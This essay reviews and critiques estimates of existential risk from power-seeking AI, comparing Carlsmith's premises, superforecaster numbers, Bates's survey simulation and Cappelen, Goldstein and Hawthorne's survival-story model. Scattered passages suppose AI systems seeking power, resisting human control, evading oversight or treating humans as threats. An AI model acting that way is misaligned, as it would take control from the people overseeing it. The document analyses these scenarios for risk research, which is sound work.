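The six premises describe only one route to catastrophe. A system might escape into use even though nobody found it attractive to deploy. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Systems that don't quite count as APS might seek power anyway. Each of these routes makes a premise false but still ends in catastrophe, so the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, though he called the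 adjustment especially unprincipled. He told a reader of the draft that he didn't think such routes made up more than about half the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10 percent.

Carlsmith's estimate is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also had more general doubts, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

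### The multiple-stage objection

One reader of the draft thought the whole method must have gone wrong. An estimate of 5 or 6 percent means being about 94 percent confident that the catastrophe won't happen, and to this reader the world already looked like one in which it would. The reader suspected what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which somebody splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a misleadingly small number.

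A multi-step estimate can go wrong in two main ways. The simpler one is that forecasters are reluctant to use high probabilities. If six steps each have a 98 percent chance, the product is 89 percent. A forecaster who gives each step only 90 percent, feeling that nothing so speculative deserves more, will get 53 percent. Each extra step then lowers the result by another tenth, even when the step is almost certain.

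The other mistake is failing to update on the earlier steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each has either a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of happening, with even odds between the two values. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each 50 percent and multiply them to get 25 percent. But a single fact, such as how competently the world handles AI, may make both steps likely or both unlikely. If the first step then happens, the odds are 9 to 1 that the world is one where both were likely, and the chance of the second step is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10, or 82 percent. The correct product is half of that, or 41 percent. This is the same kind of inference as the one about competent and careless humanity, except that the evidence is a failure instead of a survival.

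This mistake is easy to make with Carlsmith's later premises. Anyone estimating the chance of disempowerment has to imagine a world where people wanted APS systems, found safe ones much harder to build, deployed dangerous ones anyway and let them do a trillion dollars of damage. They may instead picture today's world with one problem added. Carlsmith did say that things would be "looking dire" by then, but it is hard to judge whether his estimate of 40 percent is high enough to reflect that.

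Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the report and raised the same objection. He used three steps, giving 85 percent for feasibility, 95 percent for something like Carlsmith's difficulty premise, and 95 percent for catastrophe after that, which multiply to about 77 percent. This is fifteen times Carlsmith's figure, but the number of steps explains little of the difference. Carlsmith's three later premises multiply to about 25 percent, while Soares gives 95 percent for that part of the argument. Soares also thought the long list of requirements belonged to survival, because survival needed many things to go right. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne later built their own chain from ways to survive.

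Carlsmith replied to the general objection by saying that short arguments leave steps unstated. Someone who forecasts catastrophe directly still assumes that people will want these systems, that they will deploy unsafe ones and that nobody will stop the damage. Leaving those assumptions out of the calculation doesn't make them true. A forecaster who commented on the draft added that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that going through the necessary steps usually corrects this. Both replies seem right. The objection is a reason to check a long chain against a direct estimate, but it doesn't show which to believe when they differ.

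Carlsmith tried a check of this sort by reducing the argument to three premises. He kept 65 percent for feasibility, and assigned 35 percent to difficulty without first assuming strong incentives and 20 percent to catastrophe given the first two premises. The product is 4.6 percent, so halving the number of steps didn't raise his estimate. It should have risen slightly, because the short version includes cases without strong incentives that the long version leaves out. But the test is weak, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions and admitted that he was too used to the six premises for the exercise to do much.

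The gap is clearer for another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose six probabilities multiply to 44 percent but who gave 65 percent as his overall estimate. He too was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, but some of the extra 21 percentage points could also come from routes to catastrophe that the premises miss.

Two reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and one who was anonymous, both put the overall risk by 2070 at 2 percent, but they disagreed about how dangerous APS systems would be. Wallace thought there was only a 10 percent chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070. His remaining numbers imply a 17 percent risk if they are, counting any permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe. The anonymous reviewer put feasibility at 90 percent, which implies a conditional risk of 2.5 percent, about a seventh of Wallace's. Evidence of fast AI progress should therefore raise Wallace's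 overall estimate much more than the anonymous reviewer's, since the latter already considered feasibility very likely.

### The superforecasters

In 2023, superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, carried out a larger check. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for the review. The forecasters first gave their numbers alone, then discussed them as a team on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. The published figures are medians of the final answers. Carlsmith compared them with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

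| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They gave a 42 percent chance, twice his 21 percent, that people would be able and eager to build APS systems and would find safe ones much harder to build. But they were far more optimistic about what would happen next, putting the chance of catastrophe given those premises at 0.5 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 25 percent. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes from expecting people to contain dangerous systems, not from their views on how fast AI will progress or how hard it is to align.

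Part of the difference comes from a step that Carlsmith regarded as substantially a question of ethics, so he saw less reason to defer to the superforecasters on it. They gave only a 40 percent chance that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans by power-seeking AI would be an existential catastrophe, while he gave 95 percent. Using his figure for this step would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, still a tenth of Carlsmith's overall estimate.

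Good Judgment also asked for the overall probability that all six premises were true, and the answer was 1 percent, five times the product of the medians for the individual premises. The survey included a question, written to test for the multiple-stage fallacy, on whether forecasters' direct estimates differed from the numbers they got by multiplying. The fallacy could explain the fivefold gap, but so could the use of medians, because a product of medians can be too low even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters give two steps 90 and 10 percent, 10 and 90 percent, and 10 and 10 percent. Their own products are 9, 9 and 1 percent, with a median of 9. The median for each step is 10 percent, and multiplying those gives 1. Working out how much of the gap came from faulty reasoning would require the forecasters' individual answers.

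They also estimated that, if somebody develops AGI by 2070, there is a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40 percent chance, almost the same as the 41 percent that Beckstead's timeline implies. Their unconditional risk from AGI built by 2070 is therefore about 2.4 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for Beckstead, and almost all of the difference comes from m.

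The 6 percent is also much higher than the same group's 1 percent for catastrophe by 2070. Making the 1 percent conditional on feasibility, by dividing it by their 80 percent for feasibility, raises it only to 1.25 percent, so most of the gap remains. The 6 percent concerns AGI, which they evidently regarded as a more demanding milestone than APS systems, and it allows another 130 years for the catastrophe. Carlsmith wondered whether the two definitions differed enough to justify 80 percent for APS systems and 40 percent for AGI.

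Carlsmith lowered his own estimate a little after the superforecasters gave lower numbers than his. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, doubted how far skill at shorter forecasts carries over to questions about 2070, and had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. But he accepted that the lower numbers should make him less confident, since higher ones would have made him more confident.

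### Bates's simulation

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most about the later steps, and nobody can be sure whose numbers to use. In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist, argued in an entry for the Future Fund's competition that this uncertainty was a reason for optimism, and calculated a best estimate of 1.6 percent.

Bates surveyed readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, and received 42 responses, 14 of them from people who considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that Bates took the invention of AGI as given and removed the 2070 deadline for catastrophe, to match the Fund's conditional question. Bates also added a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AGI to cause human extinction. A respondent who feared misuse would therefore lower Bates's figure without believing that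 AI was any safer.

Bates also had not intended the survey to assume that no other existential catastrophe had happened first. Some respondents assumed this and so left out s, while others included the possibility of an earlier catastrophe in their answers. Bates listed this as the survey's most important omission and thought it had made the answers slightly too high.

The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity sees no sign of aliens. Bates's program picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, then another respondent's answer to the second, and so on. It multiplied the six answers to make one simulated chain and did this 5,000 times. Just over half of the chains had a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent had a risk of 50 percent or more.

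Many chains come out low because a high answer can't cancel a low one. Multiplying four answers of 60 percent by one of 10 percent gives 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent leaves that unchanged. With six draws from a varied group of people, most chains include at least one low number.

The two-step example shows the same effect. If the steps are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, with products of 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. The median is 9 percent, so most of these worlds are fairly safe. But the mean is 25 percent, the same as multiplying 50 percent by 50 percent and ignoring uncertainty. When steps are independent, spreading out the possible values while keeping each step's average the same lowers the typical product but always leaves the mean product unchanged.

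The same is true of Bates's data. A commenter on the essay predicted that the mean of the simulated chains would match the product of the average answers to the six questions. Bates calculated that product and got 9.74 percent, compared with 9.65 percent from the simulation, and attributed the small difference to missing answers.

### Why 1.6 percent is not a betting probability

The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds. Calculating it means converting each probability to odds, so that 20 percent becomes 1 to 4, multiplying all n odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. Very small probabilities strongly influence this mean. A chain with a risk of one in a million lowers the result much more than a chain with a risk of one in a thousand, although the two hardly differ in how much danger they add.

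The Future Fund had asked for odds at which someone would be willing to bet. A commenter who worked for the FTX Foundation, but had no part in the judging, explained why the geometric mean doesn't supply them. Suppose a player wins a game if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2 percent or 98 percent of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The chance of winning is then either 1 or 49 percent, which averages 25 percent, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9 percent. If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, the player gains $5 a game on average, but someone who believed the 9 percent figure would expect to lose $11 a game and refuse to play.

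The same point follows from a simpler calculation with Bates's own results. According to another commenter, 7.6 percent of the simulated chains had a risk above 35 percent. Those chains alone add at least 0.076 × 35, or about 2.7, percentage points to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6 percent.

Bates answered that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining forecasts, but expressed only a weak preference for it and said the spread of risks mattered more than any single average. Some evidence supports using it when the forecasters have similar ability and have studied the same question. But Bates's chains are possible values for the risk, not forecasts that anyone made, and the probability of an event is the ordinary mean of its possible values.

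The choice of average would have affected eligibility for the Fund's prize money. A convincing case for 1.6 percent would have qualified for the top prize, while 9.65 percent would have been too high even for the smaller one.

### Optimists and pessimists

Even 9.65 percent may be too low, because the simulation mixes answers from different people. One commenter imagined two forecasters, Aida, who gives every step 10 percent, and Bjorn, who gives every step 99. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94 percent. Anyone who trusts them equally should put the risk at about 47 percent. But if a program builds new chains by choosing randomly between their answers at each step, the mean falls to 2.6 percent. Most of the new chains combine some of her answers with some of his, so they represent neither forecaster's view.

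Mixing ignores that someone who is right about one step is probably more likely to be right about the next. Aida and Bjorn probably disagree about something that affects every step, such as how well governments and companies will respond to danger, so evidence that Bjorn was wrong about the first step should reduce confidence in his other answers too. The same kind of correlation raised the mean from 25 to 41 percent in the two-step example.

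This can be tested with the survey data. Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together and reported the averages in reply to a comment.

| How the answers are combined | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Different people's answers, mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the ordinary mean, to 17.3 percent, though some of the difference may come from missing answers. This is slightly above Beckstead's 15 percent. So although the survey was the basis for an estimate of 1.6 percent, averaging what its respondents actually believed gives no reason to think that Beckstead's figure was too high.

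Mixing could be defended if some people give high or low answers to everything out of temperament. Their answers would then be correlated even though the real steps are not, and mixing would remove a human error instead of hiding a real correlation. Survey answers alone can't show whether the correlation comes from temperament or from the steps themselves. Bates found modest correlations between answers and judged that they might have lowered the result by about half.

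The low figure also depends on a small number of extreme answers. Leaving out the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6 to about 7 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave the difficulty premise a 0.1 percent chance and disempowerment 0.5 percent, and arrived at a total of 0.00002 percent. His total would have about the same effect as a zero in an ordinary mean of the reviewers' totals, but it would lower a geometric mean far more, and a total ten times smaller would lower it further.

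### What the spread is good for

Bates's stronger claim was that a single average hides information people could use. Commenting on the essay, Bates compared the problem to buying a house with a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year, then learning from a builder that the chance is 50 percent for houses wired by someone named Smith and 1 percent for all others. If Smith wired about one house in five, the average is still 10 percent, and that is still the right number for a bet. But the owner has a good reason to find out who did the wiring, since a Smith house needs rewiring at once and any other needs very little.

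If AI is either very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all, research that shows which is true could be worth more than precautions designed for a medium risk. Bates thought the most informative question was whether humanity could stop an AI system that was trying to take power. The self-described experts put the chance of failing to stop it at about three in four, and the other respondents put it at about one in two. This gap accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most on this question.

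However, the survey can't show how much further research could change people's estimates. One person may be certain that the risk is 50 percent, as with a coin toss. Another may think it is equally likely to be 1 percent or 99 percent, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. Both would write 50 percent on Bates's form, but only the second would learn much about the risk from research into the difficulty of alignment. The spread in the simulation comes from differences between people's answers. To learn what a funder would need to know, Bates would have had to ask each person how much their own answer might change, and what would change it.

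## Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's four ways of surviving AI

Carlsmith multiplied the chances of things that would have to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from things that could go right. The three philosophers consider a short argument for doom, in which AI systems become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity. They describe four main ways in which humanity could escape:

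- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI arrives, and people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" here means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. Any one of the four ways of surviving is enough to save humanity, so doom requires all four to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare this to the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only if there is a path through every slice.

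They hope this framing will shift the burden of proof. A sceptic can dismiss any detailed story of destruction as speculation, but when asked to name the safeguard that will save us and say how likely it is to work, may have to speculate too. Doom still requires several things to happen together, however, so the multiple-stage objection to Carlsmith's method applies here too.

### What the four chances are conditional on

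Each figure is the chance that a safeguard works if the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and his co-authors give the example of a castaway who might be rescued by either of two boat companies. To work out the chance of being stranded, the castaway needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first one doesn't. In the same way, 50 percent for oversight means a 50 percent chance that oversight works in a world where extremely powerful AI exists, no ban has held, and the systems' goals do not protect humanity. Someone who pictures today's AI with better monitoring is estimating the chance of success at an easier task.

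The event being estimated also differs from those in earlier estimates. Doom here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover futures in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith would probably count many of those futures as catastrophes. But this estimate covers a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's stops at 2070.

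Doom also includes some cases in which people use AI to destroy humanity. A technical plateau, as Cappelen and colleagues define it, must rule out AI that could destroy humanity in the hands of terrorists as well as AI that could do so by itself. But if a weaker system gave a very powerful terrorist group the last bit of help it needed, they would allow a reader to count the result as destruction by something other than AI. yieldthought's AGI-1 is close to this borderline case. The reader's choice determines whether such an attack adds to the figure for AI or counts among the dangers that humanity must survive first.

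### The main challenge to each

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue against a technical plateau by pointing out that AI systems may help to improve AI, and that performance has so far risen predictably with computing power. Superintelligence may not be necessary, since millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons could be dangerous enough. They accept that a shortage of training data or the need for a new design could cause delays, but think such delays matter more over decades than over millennia. Their argument therefore depends largely on the long period they consider, and someone who rejects a permanent plateau could still expect one that lasts until 2070.

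A cultural plateau depends on a ban, which requires countries and companies to agree that AI threatens everyone, give up large rewards, and trust their rivals to do the same. The ban must then last for thousands of years, and none of the precedents Cappelen and colleagues discuss has shaped a technology for that long. They think accidents could lead to a ban, so they argue that preventing an accident may prevent a ban. Two commentators, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggested that unrest over automation might lead to one instead. Cappelen and colleagues replied that discontented workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy.

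Alignment requires only that an AI have no interest in destroying humanity. However, companies want AI workers that help them against competitors, and any powerful system may compete with people for resources or resist their attempts to control it. Building harmless systems wouldn't end the risk either, because if some of them flew off into space and left us alone, AI companies would go back to work on systems they could exploit.

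Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that this doesn't show that the conflict would be destructive, since states have conflicting goals and don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter each other because their powers are comparable, which may not be true of humans and superintelligent AI. They add that they never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely. That seems right, but it means the challenge is a reason to doubt alignment and can't be used to estimate a number for the table.

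Oversight is hard to sustain because small risks accumulate. Every method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. Suppose powerful misaligned systems exist for 3,000 years, with the same chance of a fatal failure each year. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, oversight has a 95 percent chance of lasting 50 years but only a 5 percent chance of lasting all 3,000. A 50 percent chance of lasting the whole period requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,300.

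Better safety tools could change this. If the yearly risk started at 1 in 1,000 and fell by 2 percent a year, the total risk would stay below about 5 percent however long the systems existed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that progress will be so smooth. They expect new capabilities to sometimes outpace safety methods, and over thousands of years a few such periods may be enough for a catastrophe.

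### The calculations

Cappelen and colleagues work out the results for several imaginary forecasters, without endorsing a single set of probabilities. In the table, the first four columns of figures give the chance each forecaster assigns to a safeguard working if the earlier ones fail. The next two columns split the result into the chance that both plateaus fail, so that powerful AI arrives, and the chance of doom if it does.

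| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Powerful AI arrives | Doom if it does | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
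| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan think powerful AI is about equally likely to arrive, but the cultural plateau fan's total risk is higher because they think it would be more than twice as dangerous. The moderate optimist puts the risk from powerful AI at 25 percent, compared with the alignment fan's 30, but has less than a third of the alignment fan's overall risk because of a strong belief in plateaus. Learning that neither plateau will hold would quadruple the moderate optimist's overall figure but raise the alignment fan's by only about two fifths.

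Two of the paper's published statements are wrong. A "hesitant pessimist" gives each of the four safeguards a 5 to 25 percent chance of working, which puts the chance of doom between about 32 percent (0.75 to the fourth power) and 81 percent. The paper gives the lower figure as about 24 percent, which would require a 30 percent chance for each safeguard. It also states that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their chances of doom. Their chances of survival, 99.99 and 34 percent, differ by a factor of less than three.

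From this they conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If plateaus have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, powerful AI has at least a 20 percent chance of arriving. Keeping the risk of doom below 5 percent then requires at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight works. The arithmetic is right, but 75 percent is not extreme confidence. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises were 99.5 percent confident at a comparable stage of his argument, though only for the period to 2070. The 5 percent estimate is only as strong as the case against such high confidence, which rests on the four challenges.

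### Safeguards that fail together

The table, like Carlsmith's premises, is easy to misuse if one fact about the world affects several steps. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges as structurally independent, but they concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since an AI in conflict with humanity is harder to control.

Someone who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right should put the chance of doom at about 33 percent, the average of 0.01 and 65.61 percent. This person's average for each safeguard is 50 percent, the same as the moderate optimist's, but multiplying those averages gives only 6.25 percent. That is too low because each failure is evidence that the pessimist is right, which makes the next failure more likely. For this person, the chances in the table should be 50, 18, 11 and 10 percent.

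Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar point about a forecaster who has no idea how likely any of the four safeguards is and so gives each 50 percent. People will probably oversee powerful AI with the help of other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned, and by the time oversight is needed, alignment has already failed. If this method accounted for half of oversight's 50 percent, 25 percent is left, and the probability of doom rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33 percent, but it is 50 percent of the original figure. Grossi then treats a ban as a third kind of oversight, which has also failed by this stage. That leaves a third of the 50 percent, or about 17 percent, and raises the probability of doom to 10.4 percent.

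These corrections apply only to a forecaster who chose 50 percent for oversight without first supposing, as the paper instructs, that alignment had failed. Grossi's numbers also aren't quite consistent. If aligned AI always provides oversight, as Grossi assumes, and alignment has a 50 percent chance, this kind of oversight should have at least a 50 percent chance too, not the 25 percent in the calculation. But the corrections go in the right direction, and the mistake they address is easy to make.

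Another problem with giving everything 50 percent is that the answer depends on how many safeguards one counts. If we merge the two plateaus into one safeguard, and alignment and oversight into another, and give each 50 percent, the doom figure is 25 percent instead of 6.25 percent. The 6.25 percent is a fair illustration of the method, but not what somebody who knows nothing about AI should believe.

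### Ways of surviving that nobody listed

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that readers could add a further safeguard to cover survival stories the paper doesn't list. Grossi doubts that anyone could put a number on it. If the safeguard had a 50 percent chance of working, the probability of doom would fall from 6.25 to 3.1 percent. If it turned out to be four separate stories, each with a 50 percent chance, the probability would be 0.39 percent. Forecasts of new technology have often missed what mattered most. Bell Laboratories, for example, at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give a number or even a range for the probability of doom, only a figure conditional on some assumption about the unlisted stories.

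Leonard Dung, another commentator, drew the milder conclusion that leaving out ways to survive makes the result an upper bound. In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* (2025), the three philosophers accept this in principle. They are also willing to add a fifth story that Dung proposed, in which aligned AI systems hold misaligned ones in check. If this had a 20 percent chance of working after the other four failed, the moderate optimist's figure would fall from 6.25 to 5 percent.

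They doubt that the overestimate is large, however. They compare their list to a list of reasons why a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. It would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list. But people know why friends miss parties because it happens often, while nobody has experience of surviving extremely powerful AI, so the list of ways to survive is much less likely to be complete.

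Dung suggested using this method alongside more direct models of catastrophe, which may give a lower bound, as Carlsmith's does. Carlsmith's 5.1 percent and the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent do not establish a narrow range for the risk, because the two figures cover very different periods and the moderate optimist is imaginary.

### Adding catastrophes from other causes

The calculations so far leave out the possibility that a nuclear war or a pandemic destroys humanity first, which amounts to setting s to 1 in the notation of the first section. Cappelen and his co-authors leave readers to work out this complication themselves.

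Suppose that, whether or not the four safeguards work, something else has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity before AI can. The moderate optimist's risk from AI then falls from 6.25 to 5.6 percent (0.9 × 6.25), and overall risk rises to 15.6 percent (10 + 5.6).

Cappelen and colleagues propose to subtract instead. They would take the chance of destruction by other causes out of the survival stories, calculate the overall chance of destruction, and then subtract the other causes to find the part due to AI. Taken literally, this leaves the risk from AI where it was. Survival falls from 93.75 to 83.75 percent, overall risk rises to 16.25 percent, and subtracting 10 gives 6.25 percent again. (Anyone who skips the adjustment and subtracts 10 from the original 6.25 gets a negative probability.)

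The two methods differ in how they count futures that would have faced both dangers. Out of 1,600 futures, AI would destroy 100 if nothing else came first. The other danger destroys 160, and if it strikes regardless of how AI would have turned out, 10 of those are among the 100. AI then destroys 90, or 5.6 percent. Subtraction takes all 160 from the 1,500 futures that would have survived AI, which is correct only if the other danger never strikes a future that AI would have destroyed.

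The error is small for the moderate optimist but not for the pessimist. With a 30 percent danger from other causes, the pessimist's risk from AI should fall from 66 to 46 percent, but subtracting that danger from the chance of survival leaves the risk at 66. A danger above about 34 percent would make the pessimist's chance of survival negative.

If the other danger came after AI, the risk from AI would stay at 6.25 percent and the other danger would end a tenth of the remaining futures, or 9.4 percent of the total. The order changes how the risk is split between the two causes, but the overall risk is 15.6 percent either way.

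AI may also affect the risk from other dangers. Cappelen and his co-authors note that sophisticated AI could make humanity less likely to die of something else, so a plateau in AI progress might leave those other risks higher. In their replies to critics, they mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build AI before either had built anything very powerful. In their model, this would count as destruction from another cause, though many people would blame AI for it.

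### Doom given a strategy

Cappelen and colleagues remark in a footnote that the probability of doom conditional on a safety strategy may matter more for decisions than the unconditional probability. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument for "action-conditional" figures.

Suppose the moderate optimist's 50 percent for a ban is an average of two equally likely cases. A ban has an 80 percent chance of succeeding if people campaign seriously for it and a 20 percent chance if they don't. Doom is then 2.5 percent likely with a campaign and 10 percent likely without one. The unconditional estimate is the average of the two, 6.25 percent. A government deciding whether to join the campaign could not tell from that average that a serious campaign lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points.

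One safeguard may also affect another. Grossi imagines a campaign that cuts off funding for AI research but fails to stop powerful AI, which develops mostly by improving itself. People then understand it less well and have outdated tools for controlling it. Grossi suggests that something similar happened after nuclear accidents, when reactor research slowed and older, less safe designs stayed in use. The AI might also learn from the record that humans had tried to prevent its existence, and treat them as a threat.

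If a failed campaign reduced the chance of oversight from 50 to 20 percent, the chance of doom with the campaign in the example would be 4 percent, still well below the 10 percent without it. But if the campaign raised the chance of a ban only from 20 to 40 percent, and failure reduced the chance of oversight by the same amount, the chance of doom would be 12 percent and it would be better not to campaign. Grossi says that the model doesn't really represent this effect. A forecaster can include it in the chance of oversight, which already assumes that no ban has held, but only as an average over worlds with and without a campaign. Separate figures for each strategy would show the effect directly.

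A risk estimate conditional on a strategy must describe the effect of adopting that strategy, not the risk in worlds where people happen to adopt it. For example, governments might attempt a ban mainly after a frightening accident, in worlds where AI is unusually dangerous. Doom could then be more common in worlds where governments attempt a ban than in worlds where they don't, even if every attempt made doom less likely.

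Cappelen and his co-authors recommend different work depending on which story seems most promising: preparing to turn accidents into bans, treating AI systems well and perhaps giving them rights, or building better tools to detect and disable dangerous systems. The table also gives some guidance on where progress would help most. For the alignment fan, raising alignment's chance of success by ten percentage points would reduce the chance of doom from 21.6 to 17.3 percent, while the same increase for a ban would reduce it only to 18.9 percent, because ten points remove a fifth of alignment's remaining chance of failure but only an eighth of the ban's. So in this model an equal gain helps most where success is already most likely, though it may well be easier to gain those ten points from a safeguard that few people have worked on.

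### Existential outcomes with and without a catastrophe first

All the figures in the table also depend on what counts as doom. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), raised the possibility that humanity survives but lives very badly for a long time. She also distinguished risks that strike all at once from those that build up slowly. Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their definition of existential risk left out long-term low welfare, but said their long time frame allowed for both slow and sudden disasters.

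Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper dated October 2026, turn a similar distinction into a formula. They count three outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity can never recover, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. They then separate the cases that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that do not:

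existential risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance of an existential outcome given the catastrophe) + chance of an existential outcome without one

The last term covers futures in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI until they can no longer take them back, perhaps while remaining healthy and rich. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires over a trillion dollars of damage, so his total might not include such a smooth handover.

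Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, so the ones here are invented. In this example, the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent, and the chance of an existential outcome after one is 25 percent, which contributes 5 points to the total risk. The chance that an existential outcome happens with no prior catastrophe is 4 percent, so the total is 9 percent. The conversion from the first section would divide 9 percent by 20 percent and give a risk of 45 percent given a catastrophe, but the right answer is 25 percent. That conversion works for AGI because a misalignment catastrophe can't happen without it. Since an existential outcome can happen without a prior catastrophe, one has to subtract those 4 points before dividing.

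One also cannot multiply the chances of avoiding each of the three outcomes, because the same failure may cause more than one. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding permanent collapse and an 80 percent chance of avoiding permanent loss of influence. Multiplying gives a 64 percent chance of avoiding both, but the true figure could be anywhere from 60 percent, if the two outcomes never happened together, to 80 percent, if they always did.

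If preparations for recovery, such as stored knowledge and institutions able to survive, reduced the chance that a catastrophe leads to an existential outcome from 25 to 10 percent, the total would fall from 9 to 6 percent. The 4 points from a gradual handover would remain, because those futures involve no disaster to recover from.

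## Ord's table of risks and an experiment on dividing money among them

Cappelen and colleagues left readers to estimate the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first. In a table in *The Precipice*, Toby Ord had already estimated the chance that each of a range of dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's odds | As a percentage |
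|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other dangers of human origin | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
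| Ord's total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The "other dangers" are dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

The small numbers at the bottom of the table have the best evidence. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord pointed out that our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1 percent risk per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 in a billion, so the natural risk must be far lower. There is no such record for AI or engineered pandemics. The four largest entries make up 98 percent of the sum, and all four rest on judgement.

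Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is over 300 times as likely as a natural one to end humanity's prospects, mainly because someone may be trying to cause that outcome. A natural disease kills its hosts only as far as that helps it spread. He attributes little of his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics to research accidents, so most of it comes from the risk of deliberate harm by armies, terrorists or cults. Of the risks in his table, this is the closest to the misuse yieldthought feared.

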